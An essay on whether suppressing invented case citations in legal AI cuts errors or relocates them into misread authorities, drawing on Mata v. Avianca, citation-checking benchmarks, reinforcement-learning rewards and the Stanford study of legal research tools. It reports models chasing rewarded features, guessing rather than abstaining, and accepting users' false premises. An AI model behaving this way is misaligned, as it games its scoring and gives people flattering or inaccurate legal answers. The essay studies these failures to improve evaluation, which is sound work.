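# Whether suppressing fabricated legal citations reduces legal reasoning errors or only relocates them

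## How can a legal citation be wrong, and which faults does an existence check catch?

Language models that write about law sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. Lawyers, and people who represent themselves, have included such citations in court filings, and judges have sanctioned them for it. Invented cases are the easiest legal error for a computer to find, since a program can look them up, so courts, tool makers and the people who train models have tended to address them first. It is less clear what then happens to other errors. A citation can be wrong in several ways, and checking whether the case exists misses most of them.

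The first such case to draw wide attention involved more than one kind of fault. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that one of them had researched with ChatGPT, and for standing by its cases after the court had questioned them. Their client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline, and it supplied them.

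The filings that made *Mata* famous for invented cases also misused real ones. Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases cited in the brief, and they told the court that the few they did find "do not stand for the propositions for which they are cited". Damien Charlotin codes *Mata* as ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his running database of court decisions, which had 1,455 entries by mid-May 2026. His count probably covers more than the brief, since Judge Castel lists six real decisions misused within one invented opinion, which Mata's lawyers filed when he ordered them to produce their cases.

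### What a citation does

A judge can rely on a legal argument only if every step in it is sound. The lawyer first states a proposition, such as "an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit for suing it", and cites an authority for it, such as a case or statute. If the authority is a case, the argument rests on its holding, which is what the court decided on the legal question before it. The lawyer then applies the law to the client's facts and draws a conclusion, which in *Mata* was that the suit was filed in time.

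*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) to explain the parts of a legal citation. The citation gives the names of the parties, then the volume, the series of law reports and the first page of the decision, then the page that supports the point (the "pincite"), then the court and the year. Some citations also say what happened to the case later. Lawyers also put a signal such as *see* or *cf.* in front to tell the reader how closely the authority fits the proposition. LawProse's *Sweat the Signals*, a lesson for legal writers, treats a badly chosen signal as a less serious fault of the same kind as fabrication.

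### The faults, from easiest to hardest to detect

The most obvious fault is citing an invented case. In a Nevada suit, *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal usage for the *ABA Journal*, calls wholesale fabrication the easy case in retrospect.

An invented case name attached to a real citation number takes slightly more care to catch, because a search by number alone turns up a real opinion. ChatGPT gave Schwartz a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, at 925 F.3d 1339. Castel traced that number to *J.D. v. Azar*, a real decision by a different court on a different subject. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that shares its number.

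A false quotation attributes words to a real authority that does not contain them. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* attributed to the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence about the power of courts "to police themselves" that does not appear in the decision. Such a sentence may still state the law correctly. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026), an appellate specialist, describes nearly filing a false quotation. His brief cited the same case three times. He had verified the earlier discussion of the case, and the invented quotation that followed summarized its holding accurately, so he did not notice it.

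A misread authority is a real case, correctly cited, in which the court did not decide what the brief claims. A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the opinion does not address that point. A checker can find the error only by reading *Blackwell*.

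Other authorities are real and correctly described but carry little or no weight in the court hearing the case. Castel recalls a 1993 ruling, *United States v. Salameh*, in which the judge admonished a lawyer for not disclosing that their only supporting decision had been overturned on appeal. A decision can also carry less weight because it comes from a different court. The fake *Varghese* opinion attributed a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, to the Second Circuit in New York. A trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit's decisions but may disagree with the Third Circuit's.

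The last fault is a bad inference from sound authority. Suppose a brief correctly cites section 362(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code for the rule that a bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the debtor, and concludes that Mata therefore had more than two years to sue. The statute is real, in force and fairly described, but a rule that halts suits does not by itself extend a treaty's time limit for bringing them, so the brief needs further law to support its conclusion. This is unsupported reasoning, and it can occur even when every item in the citation is correct. A brief can also state the law accurately but cite the wrong support for it. In *Thomas v. Commissioner* (2024), for which Charlotin records three misrepresented cases, the US Tax Court struck out the lawyer's memorandum but imposed no fine, partly because the law it stated was accurate.

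An experiment by Liu and colleagues offers a way to test this order. They planted faults in excerpts of real appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, added case summaries written by language models, and asked five models with search tools to find the faults. The table shows the share of planted faults that the best model and one weaker model found.

| Planted fault | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
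| Non-existent case | 100% | 96.8% |
| Name and number of different cases | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| False quotation | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Misread authority | 84.0% | 49.6% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 25.5% |

Performance drops sharply when a checker has to open the opinion. It is unsettled whether false quotations or misread holdings are harder to catch. Ehrlich thinks false quotations are harder for a human reader, though a program with the full opinion need only compare strings. Wrong page numbers had the worst results because the official page breaks are mostly in paid databases. Fewer than half of the passages GPT-5 flagged were real faults. The benchmark has no category for overruled authority or bad inference, so their place at the hard end of the list is based on argument rather than these figures.

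### Two checks, and what is left for a lawyer

An existence check tests whether a legal database contains the cited authority. A support check tests whether the authority says what the writer cites it for. The simplest support check compares a quotation with the original word for word, but a full one requires a person or model to read the opinion and judge whether it supports the proposition.

When a court opinion discusses fake citations, Lexis plans to explain in a warning at the top what kind of fault each one has. A Lexis representative described four kinds to the UNC Law Library: a fictional citation, a fictional case name on a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding attributed to a real case. These match the first four faults above almost exactly.

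| Fault | Does an existence check catch it? | What finds it otherwise | On Lexis's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Yes | – | Yes |
| Invented name on a real number | Only if it compares name with number | – | Yes |
| False quotation | No | Support check, word for word | Yes |
| Misread authority | No | Support check, by reading the opinion | Yes |
| Overruled authority, or the wrong court's | No | A citator, plus a lawyer's judgment | No |
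| Sound authority, bad inference | No | A lawyer's judgment | No |

Lexis handles overruled cases through Shepard's, its citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. According to LexisNexis (2025), Shepard's now also puts an orange "At Risk" mark on cases that may be in danger. Bad inference is therefore the only fault in the table that a look-up or a comparison of texts isn't enough to catch. Courts can also require more than an existence check. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

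Neither asking the model nor checking that a citation looks right can establish that a case exists. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that it was. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) built a test that accepts a citation if its volume, year and page fall within the bounds of a known series of reports. Every case name they extracted from their trained model's answers to held-out questions passed, and they concluded that only a case database would be adequate.

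An existence check also needs a complete database. In Liu and colleagues' test set, 129 genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a free archive of American opinions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0% of them as faulty, and Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9%. Canada is better placed. CITP Blog's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes CanLII, a free database that covers every Canadian jurisdiction and lets courts expect even unrepresented parties to confirm that a case exists.

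A published rate of "hallucinated citations" may come from an existence check alone, which doesn't measure other faults. When Liu and colleagues had eight successive ChatGPT models draft court documents, they counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name and number disagreed. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They would have counted a real case cited for the wrong point as correct, so they call their figures a lower bound.

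### Why tool makers and trainers start with existence

One way to suppress invented cases is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A legal RAG system first searches a database of real decisions and statutes for passages relevant to the user's question. It then gives the model those passages along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Ehrlich accepts that this meaningfully reduces the risk of invented cases, but he argues that the database only limits which cases the model can cite and does not guarantee that what the model writes about them is correct. Stanford researchers who tested such tools call an answer "misgrounded" when the source it cites does not support its claim.

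The other way is to change the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, so its behavior depends heavily on the scoring rule. An existence reward rises when the authorities cited in an answer are real.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, built both an existence reward and a support reward for a model that works with Chinese statutes. To compute the existence reward, a program extracts the name, number and wording of each statute in the model's reasoning and finds the closest match in a database of real statutes. It accepts the citation if the wording occurs in the official text, the number agrees and the name is an accepted one. The reward is the number of genuine citations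 divided by the total, or zero if there are none. This check is stricter than one for existence alone because it also catches misquoted statutes, but it doesn't test whether the statute is relevant to the case.

Hu and colleagues found fixed rules too unreliable for scoring support, so they use another language model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, as the judge. It gives an answer 1 if the cited statutes directly support the conclusion, 0.5 if they might, and 0 if they contradict it or are irrelevant. This requires a call to a large model for every answer scored, and the judge can be wrong. The existence score mainly requires a database and a text comparison, and leaves little room for dispute. The difference is probably even larger for case law, because a statute's rule is written in its text, whereas someone has to read an opinion to work out its holding.

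A small calculation shows what an existence reward can and cannot teach. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Closing the Loop (2026)*, a proposal for training models to translate statutes into computer code, adopts because it dispenses with the second network that older methods train to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and scores them against each other:

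advantage = (answer's reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers. Two cite only real statutes and score 1, and two cite only invented ones and score 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the first pair get an advantage of +1 and the second pair −1. Training reinforces both answers in the first pair equally, even if one of them misreads its statute. If all four answers cite only real statutes, they all score 1 and get an advantage of 0, so the existence reward does not favour a correct reading over a misreading.

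## How could errors move instead of disappearing, and how would one tell?

A reward for citing cases that exist does not penalize misreading them, so training on it could have almost any effect on errors other than fabrication. The same is true of a filter that blocks unknown case names, or a judge who fines lawyers for inventing them. In a real reduction, the work has fewer errors overall and no other kind of error increases. Residual errors were there before and remain in the same number, although they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In relocation, the pressure against fabrication causes more errors of other kinds.

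### An invented example

Suppose a model writes a set of briefs with 100 citations, of which 20 are fabricated, 10 are real authorities that the model misread, and 70 are sound. These numbers are invented. The developer adds an existence check, and the model answers the same questions again without a single fabricated citation. The 20 could have gone in different ways:

- (a) The model replaces all 20 with sound authority.
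- (b) The model deletes all 20, along with the sentences they supported.
- (c) The model replaces all 20 with real cases but misreads 15 of them.

Suppose also that readers catch 95% of fabricated citations, which they can look up, and 40% of misread ones.

| | Before | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Fabricated | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
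| Total errors | 30 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Misread, as a share of citations | 10% | 10% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Misread, as a share of errors | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors that readers miss | 7 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

A rising share of misread cases does not by itself show that errors have moved. In (a), misreadings go from a third of all errors to all of them, even though the briefs improved. In (b), they rise as a share of citations, although the model made no new mistake. The number of misreadings rises only in (c), and detecting that rise requires counting them on the same set of questions before and after suppression.

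Total errors also fall in (c), from 30 to 25, so a developer who counts every error would report progress. But a judge relying on the briefs would be worse off, because the number of errors readers miss more than doubles, from 7 to 15. Readers miss 5% of fabricated citations and 60% of misread ones, so replacing fabricated citations with real ones increases the errors they miss whenever the model misreads more than one replacement in twelve (0.05 ÷ 0.60), which here means at least two of the 20.

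The catch rates that Liu and colleagues measured give a similar result. A checker as good as GPT-5 would miss 1.6 errors before the change and 4 in (c), while one as good as Qwen3.5-27B would miss 5.7 and 12.6. The better checker misses fewer errors, but the number missed more than doubles with either one.

Outcome (b) is harmless only because the model deleted the sentences along with the citations. If it deletes only the citations, the briefs contain 20 claims with no law to support them. Anyone who counts only citations will miss this unsupported reasoning.

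The choice of denominator also matters in training. Hu and colleagues reward the share of citations that are genuine, so an answer with one genuine statute and one invented statute scores 0.5. If the model adds three more genuine statutes, relevant or not, the score rises to 0.8 even though the invented statute is still there.

### Why errors might move

Removing a fabricated citation does not remove the claim it supported. If a filter had rejected *Varghese*, the invented case in *Mata*, Schwartz would still have wanted authority for the point that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit. The nearest real decisions might concern bankruptcy and some other deadline, and a model that had to cite a real case could easily have presented one of them as if it settled the question. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked in *Whiting* that fake cases appear where no real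 authority exists. If so, the nearest real case will often not support the claim.

How often this happens depends on why the model invented the case. Sometimes the model states the law correctly and good authority exists, but it garbles the case name or makes one up. A model that searches properly can then find the right case, which is outcome (a). Misreadings are likely to replace fabrications mainly where the legal claim itself was wrong or unsettled.

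Economics offers another reason to expect relocation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers will focus on the basic skills the tests measure and neglect curiosity and higher-order thinking.

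In the model, the teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into thinking skills, at a personal cost C that depends on both. The employer pays a bonus for t₁ only. The teacher adds effort on basic skills until the next unit costs as much as the bonus it brings in, and adds effort on thinking skills until the next unit would start to be a burden. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, so t₂ need not be zero.) It follows that when a larger bonus raises t₁,

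change in t₂ for each extra unit of t₁ = −C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort on thinking skills rises with that effort, and it is always positive. C₁₂ is the rate at which the same marginal cost rises with effort on basic skills. If C₁₂ is positive, the bonus draws effort away from thinking skills. When C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, each extra unit of effort on basic skills reduces effort on thinking skills by half a unit. If C₁₂ is negative, effort on either task lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other, so the bonus raises both.

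For legal AI, the measured task is citing real cases and the unmeasured one is reading them correctly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that errors will move from the first task to the second only if the two compete for effort. In the extreme case, where all effort comes from a single pool and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, they prove that the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. The equivalent would be to train the system without rewarding it for citing cases that exist. They also suggest separating the tasks, which here could mean using one system to find the cases and another to read them.

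Errors could move if avoiding fabricated citations uses up something limited, such as the length of the answer, the number of searches, or what the model can learn in a fixed amount of training. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, but capped answers at 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Average length grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250, and most answers lacked the required last line with a yes or a no. The share of properly formatted answers fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Sahoo and Shenk don't yet know whether the cap cut off the last line or the model had learned not to commit to an answer. Their reward also didn't test whether the cited cases exist, so the experiment shows rewarded features crowding out an unrewarded one, which is only part of what relocation requires.

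*LexReward* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a legal model trained with a rule-based reward for the final answer. The final answers improved, but the parts that should justify them, such as the legal basis, stagnated or declined. Only a decline would count as relocation, because stagnation means that existing errors remained. Training with a learned reward model instead improved every dimension scored, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably lead a model to neglect the legal basis.

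Scoring can also push a model to cite something when it should report that it found nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They add that a search tool doesn't change this, since guessing still scores better whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

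An existence check gives no credit for an invented case and full credit for any real one, even if it doesn't support the claim. The existence reward used by Hu and colleagues is also zero for an answer that cites no statute, so a model that has no suitable statute to cite gets a higher reward for citing an unsuitable one. Their training also rewards correct final answers throughout, which should discourage this, because an irrelevant statute is unlikely to help the model reach the right result.

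Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. The test instructions include a confidence level t, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than t sure. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 30% sure a case supports its claim would then average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points by citing it, so it does better to leave the case out. For this to reduce misreadings of real cases, the grader has to check whether each cited case supports the claim as well as whether it exists.

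### Why errors might not move

A model with a search tool has to find a real case before it can cite one, and the search often brings up the text of the opinion, which the model then has available as it writes. C₁₂ is negative in that situation, because work on finding the case also makes it easier to read the case correctly. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when C₁₂ is negative, an employer should reward the measured task more strongly, since the unmeasured one benefits too.

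A model can also pass an existence check from memory. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts that appear often in their training data. The name and number of a famous Supreme Court decision appear often, but what the decision says about a narrow procedural point may not. A model trained to avoid fabrication could learn to fall back on famous cases and still misstate what they say. The argument from reading is therefore much stronger for a tool that retrieves opinions than for a model that writes from memory.

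A model that finds no real case may also drop the claim or say that it is unsure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides some evidence that models cite less when they are allowed to admit uncertainty. The study tested twelve versions of openly available models on 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. With a plain prompt, 67.7% of answers cited at least one source. That share fell to 31.9% when the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

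It isn't clear how much of that drop was an improvement. A third of the questions had no correct citation by design, and the fall of 35.8 percentage points is slightly larger than that third, so at least some of the lost citations came from questions where a real source existed. The models may also have kept making the claims without citing anything for them, which a count of citations would not detect. Still, the result bears on the argument about guessing. Whether a model misreads a case or says nothing after a failed search probably depends on how silence is scored, and many scoring rules penalize it as much as a wrong answer.

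The last argument against relocation is that fabrication and misreading may have the same cause. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. They prove that, after its first stage of training, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on a version of that judging task, apart from correction terms they expect to be small. Facts that follow no pattern are especially hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

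A model can't work out the citation or holding of an obscure case from general principles, just as it can't work out a person's birthday. More legal text in training would supply more citations and holdings, so a developer who used it to reduce fabrication would also reduce misreadings. The proof gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and errors need not fall when that bound does, but it is a reason to expect fabrications and misreadings to rise or fall together.

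Misreading a case can also have a different cause from inventing one. Kalai and colleagues separate errors that contradict the outside world, such as an invented case, from errors that contradict the text in the prompt. Misreading an opinion supplied in the prompt is the second kind, and knowing more case law may not prevent it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three instead of one. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, reasons step by step before answering and counts letters reliably, so better reasoning may fix misreadings too. A shared cause is thus most plausible for models that write from memory, which is where the argument from reading is weakest.

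### What to look for

Under these explanations, the number of misread authorities should change on different kinds of question and in different directions. Naboulsi's set has three kinds: questions with well-known sources, questions with real but obscure sources, and questions with no sources at all.

| If this is what happens | Misread authorities on the same questions | Where the change should be largest |
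|---|---|---|
| Other errors are unaffected | Same number | Nowhere |
| Surviving claims attract the nearest real case | More | Questions with no supporting authority |
| Finding cases competes with reading them | More | Tight limits on length or searches |
| Scoring favours a guess over silence | More | Questions where the model is unsure, if silence scores zero |
| Finding a case leads the model to read it | Fewer | Tools that open the opinion |
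| A failed search leads the model to drop the claim | Same or fewer, with fewer claims | Questions with no supporting authority |
| Fabrication and misreading share a cause | Fewer | Obscure authorities |

Questions with no supporting authority are the most useful for telling whether errors have moved. A model under pressure to cite real cases can misread one, make the claim without a citation, or drop the claim, and an examiner can tell which it did by reading the answer. When a question has well-known sources, the model can find the right case whether suppression reduces errors or only relocates them, so testing only such questions would provide little evidence of relocation.

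### The ideal test

The ideal test uses the same model and questions, changes only the pressure to cite real authority, and counts every type of error. To test the effect of training, a researcher would train two identical copies of a model with the same data, number of steps and length limits. Both would receive the same basic reward, but one would also be rewarded for citing authorities that exist. To test a finished research tool, the researcher would keep the model and retrieved passages fixed and switch the check for whether cited authorities exist on and off.

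Easier comparisons change too much at once. A retrieval tool and an ordinary chatbot differ in what the model has read as well as in what it can cite, and an old model and its successor differ in nearly everything. The training method of Hu and colleagues doesn't isolate the existence reward either. It turns on six extra rewards one after another, with the existence reward fifth and the support reward sixth. Each time it retires a reward, it returns the model to the best version reached under that reward. This is a sensible way to build a good model, but one can't tell from the finished model what the existence reward did by itself.

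Lawyers would then read the answers without knowing which version produced them. They would record false quotations, misread and overruled authorities, claims with no citation, conclusions that don't follow from the law, and answers that never reach a conclusion. Sahoo and Shenk's trained model answered only about 35 of 320 questions, but when it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. Anyone who scored only the completed answers would have reported an improvement.

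The most direct way to present the results would be claim by claim. Wherever the version under no pressure to cite only real cases invents one, the lawyers would note whether the other version cites sound authority for the same point, misreads a real case, leaves the claim uncited or drops it. Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researcher would need several answers to each question from each version, and would have to compare each version's answers with one another to see how much changes by chance.

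Naboulsi comes closest to this design, at least in keeping the model fixed and changing only the prompt. The clearest result is for models that had gone through post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Asking these models for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.18% to 73.70%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the rise. However, the ideal test would pressure models to cite only sources that exist, rather than to provide a minimum number of citations.

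The study also could not have detected errors moving. Naboulsi planned to count fabricated works separately from real works cited for claims they do not support, but the language model that checked the citations never put any in the second category. The model had web search but no access to the CourtListener archive. It classified almost half of the legal citations after one look-up, labeling 90.23% of those as real. Naboulsi warns that a quick search may confirm a case name without confirming the number attached to it.

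The judge's standards also shifted during the study. It labelled 36.87% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49.09% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material had barely changed. Naboulsi checked whether the shift favoured one prompt over another and found no clear sign that it did. In a test of relocation, a shift like this could be mistaken for an effect if the judge saw all the answers from one version first, so the researcher should shuffle the answers before they are judged.

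A test of relocation should report errors per question, per citation and per claim, because the unit of counting can change the result. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricating if even one of its citations was invented, so a model that cites more will look worse even if each citation is as reliable as before. In the invented example, misreadings in (b) rise from 10% to 12.5% of citations, but their number per question does not change.

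The test also has to be large enough. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a researcher needs about 100 citations from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misreadings from 10% to 25%, as in (c), and about 2,500 from each for the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5%. Both figures assume that citations go wrong independently, so the requirement is higher if one misunderstanding spoils several citations in the same brief. A study with a few hundred citations could therefore detect relocation on the scale of (c) but miss a smaller increase that matters to the people relying on the briefs.

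## What went wrong in 2024 when legal research tools retrieved real cases?

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of errors in legal research tools, counts errors that an existence check misses. It falls well short of the ideal test because its researchers could not switch such a check on and off. They put 202 questions to three commercial tools that retrieve real legal documents, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They released their first results in May 2024, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the final version a year later. Every tool gave a false or wrongly sourced answer to at least one question in six.

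### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts. Magesh and colleagues found no clear evidence from any of the three companies to support these claims.

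The companies also meant different things by "hallucination". In a February 2024 interview, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the rest of his answer, which was about made-up case names and statutes. Two months before the interview, another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which covers much more than invented authorities. LexisNexis limited its promise to citations with a link. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation.

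Magesh and colleagues object that, under the narrow meaning, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations, whatever the question. So they tested whether the answers were true and whether the cited sources supported them.

### The questions and the tools

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their questions on 22 March 2024 so that they could not later pick the ones the tools failed. They had tried only one of the questions by then. They later reworded a few for clarity. Excluding the reworded questions lowers the tools' hallucination rates by one or two percentage points and GPT-4's by four.

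The set has four types of question:

- 80 general research questions, including bar exam problems, well-known rules such as the four factors of fair use, and how one Supreme Court decision treated an earlier one.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
- 22 questions with a false premise. One asks for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight on its way to someone's solar panels.
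- 30 factual questions, such as who wrote a given opinion or in what year a court decided a case.

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation. GPT-4 had no documents to search and was instructed to answer precisely, cite case law and not hedge unless absolutely necessary.

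### How the researchers scored an answer

Coders with legal training judged whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether its sources supported it. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A "yes" answer that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognized the right, is correct and grounded. A "yes" answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, and one that cites nothing is ungrounded. A "no" answer is incorrect.

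An answer counts as accurate if it is correct and grounded, and as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. A single false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement hardly matters to the question.

Three coders did the first round. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, scored a random sample of 48 answers again and agreed on 85.4% of them, or 41. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

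kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.77, which is good for a task requiring legal judgment. It implies that coders guessing at random would have agreed about 37% of the time. But the comparison covered only the three final outcomes, so it does not show how reliably the coders distinguished incorrect answers from misgrounded ones.

Magesh and colleagues give no separate totals for incorrect answers and misgrounded ones, meaning correct answers with the wrong source. Such totals would not show how many authorities the tools misread, because the coders judged sources only when the answer was correct. If a tool misread a case and so misstated the law, the coders marked the answer incorrect and recorded nothing about the citation. Many misread authorities, probably most, are therefore among the incorrect answers.

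### How often each tool failed

The percentages below come from the study's published counts. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

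Lexis+ AI did best on every measure except completeness. Ask Practical Law AI matched its 17% hallucination rate mainly by not answering, and when it did answer, it was wrong almost as often as GPT-4. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall but also gave fewer accurate answers, 85 compared with GPT-4's 98. Magesh and colleagues conclude that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

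### Why the tools failed

The tools list the documents they retrieve but not the passages that reach the model, so Magesh and colleagues compared those documents with the answers to infer likely causes for each hallucination. They identified four kinds of cause. The first is poor retrieval, where the tool fails to find the most relevant sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. The second is inapplicable authority, meaning a source that comes from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerns a different statute, or is no longer good law. The third is faulty reasoning, where the tool has suitable text but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The fourth is sycophancy, where the tool accepts a user's false premise.

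| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepting a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and they can add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. In absolute numbers, poor retrieval contributed to about 16 hallucinations for Lexis+ AI and 13 for Westlaw's tool, inapplicable authority to about 13 and 15, and faulty reasoning to about 10 and 40. Westlaw's tool had 32 more hallucinations, so it seems to have found suitable law about as often as Lexis+ AI did but made many more errors in reasoning from it.

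According to Magesh and colleagues, the documents Westlaw's tool retrieved often seemed relevant and helpful, but the tool still misread them. This weakens the argument that a model that has to find a case will also read it correctly.

In one example, Westlaw's tool found *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a lawsuit against the company behind the online game Second Life. The tool cited the case correctly and wrote that the court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game. The opinion contains nearly those words, but they describe an announcement by the company. A check that the case exists would pass this citation, and a program comparing the text would find most of the phrase in the opinion. To catch the error, a reader has to notice who made the announcement.

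Lexis+ AI made a different mistake in an answer about when police may search a car for a driver's identification. It wrote that officers may search places where the driver could have hidden a wallet, and named *Arturo D.* as a case upholding such a search. For support it cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned *Arturo D.* *Lopez* is a real case and the citation is correct. A lawyer who looked up only *Lopez* in a citator would not find the error, because the overturned case is *Arturo D.* The lawyer would have to read *Lopez* to see that the court describes the old rule in order to reject it.

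Lexis+ AI made a similar error on abortion law in a trial run that Magesh and colleagues left out of their results. It stated a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022 and cited a later case that described it. The cited case had a positive mark from Shepard's, LexisNexis's citator.

None of the 20 hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues print from the three tools is an invented case. In the closest example, Westlaw's tool attributed a paragraph to a real bankruptcy rule that does not contain it. In four of the ten Westlaw examples, the tool stated the opposite of what the court had decided. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples do not show how common each fault was. Magesh and colleagues also mention a law professor's report that in early 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, which suggests that even the narrow promise about citations may not always have been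 kept.

### The objections

The first published version of the study tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which LawSites pointed out is limited to practice guides and not meant for researching case law. Daniel Ho, a co-author, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw results at the end of May 2024. The Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI and about twice as many hallucinated ones.

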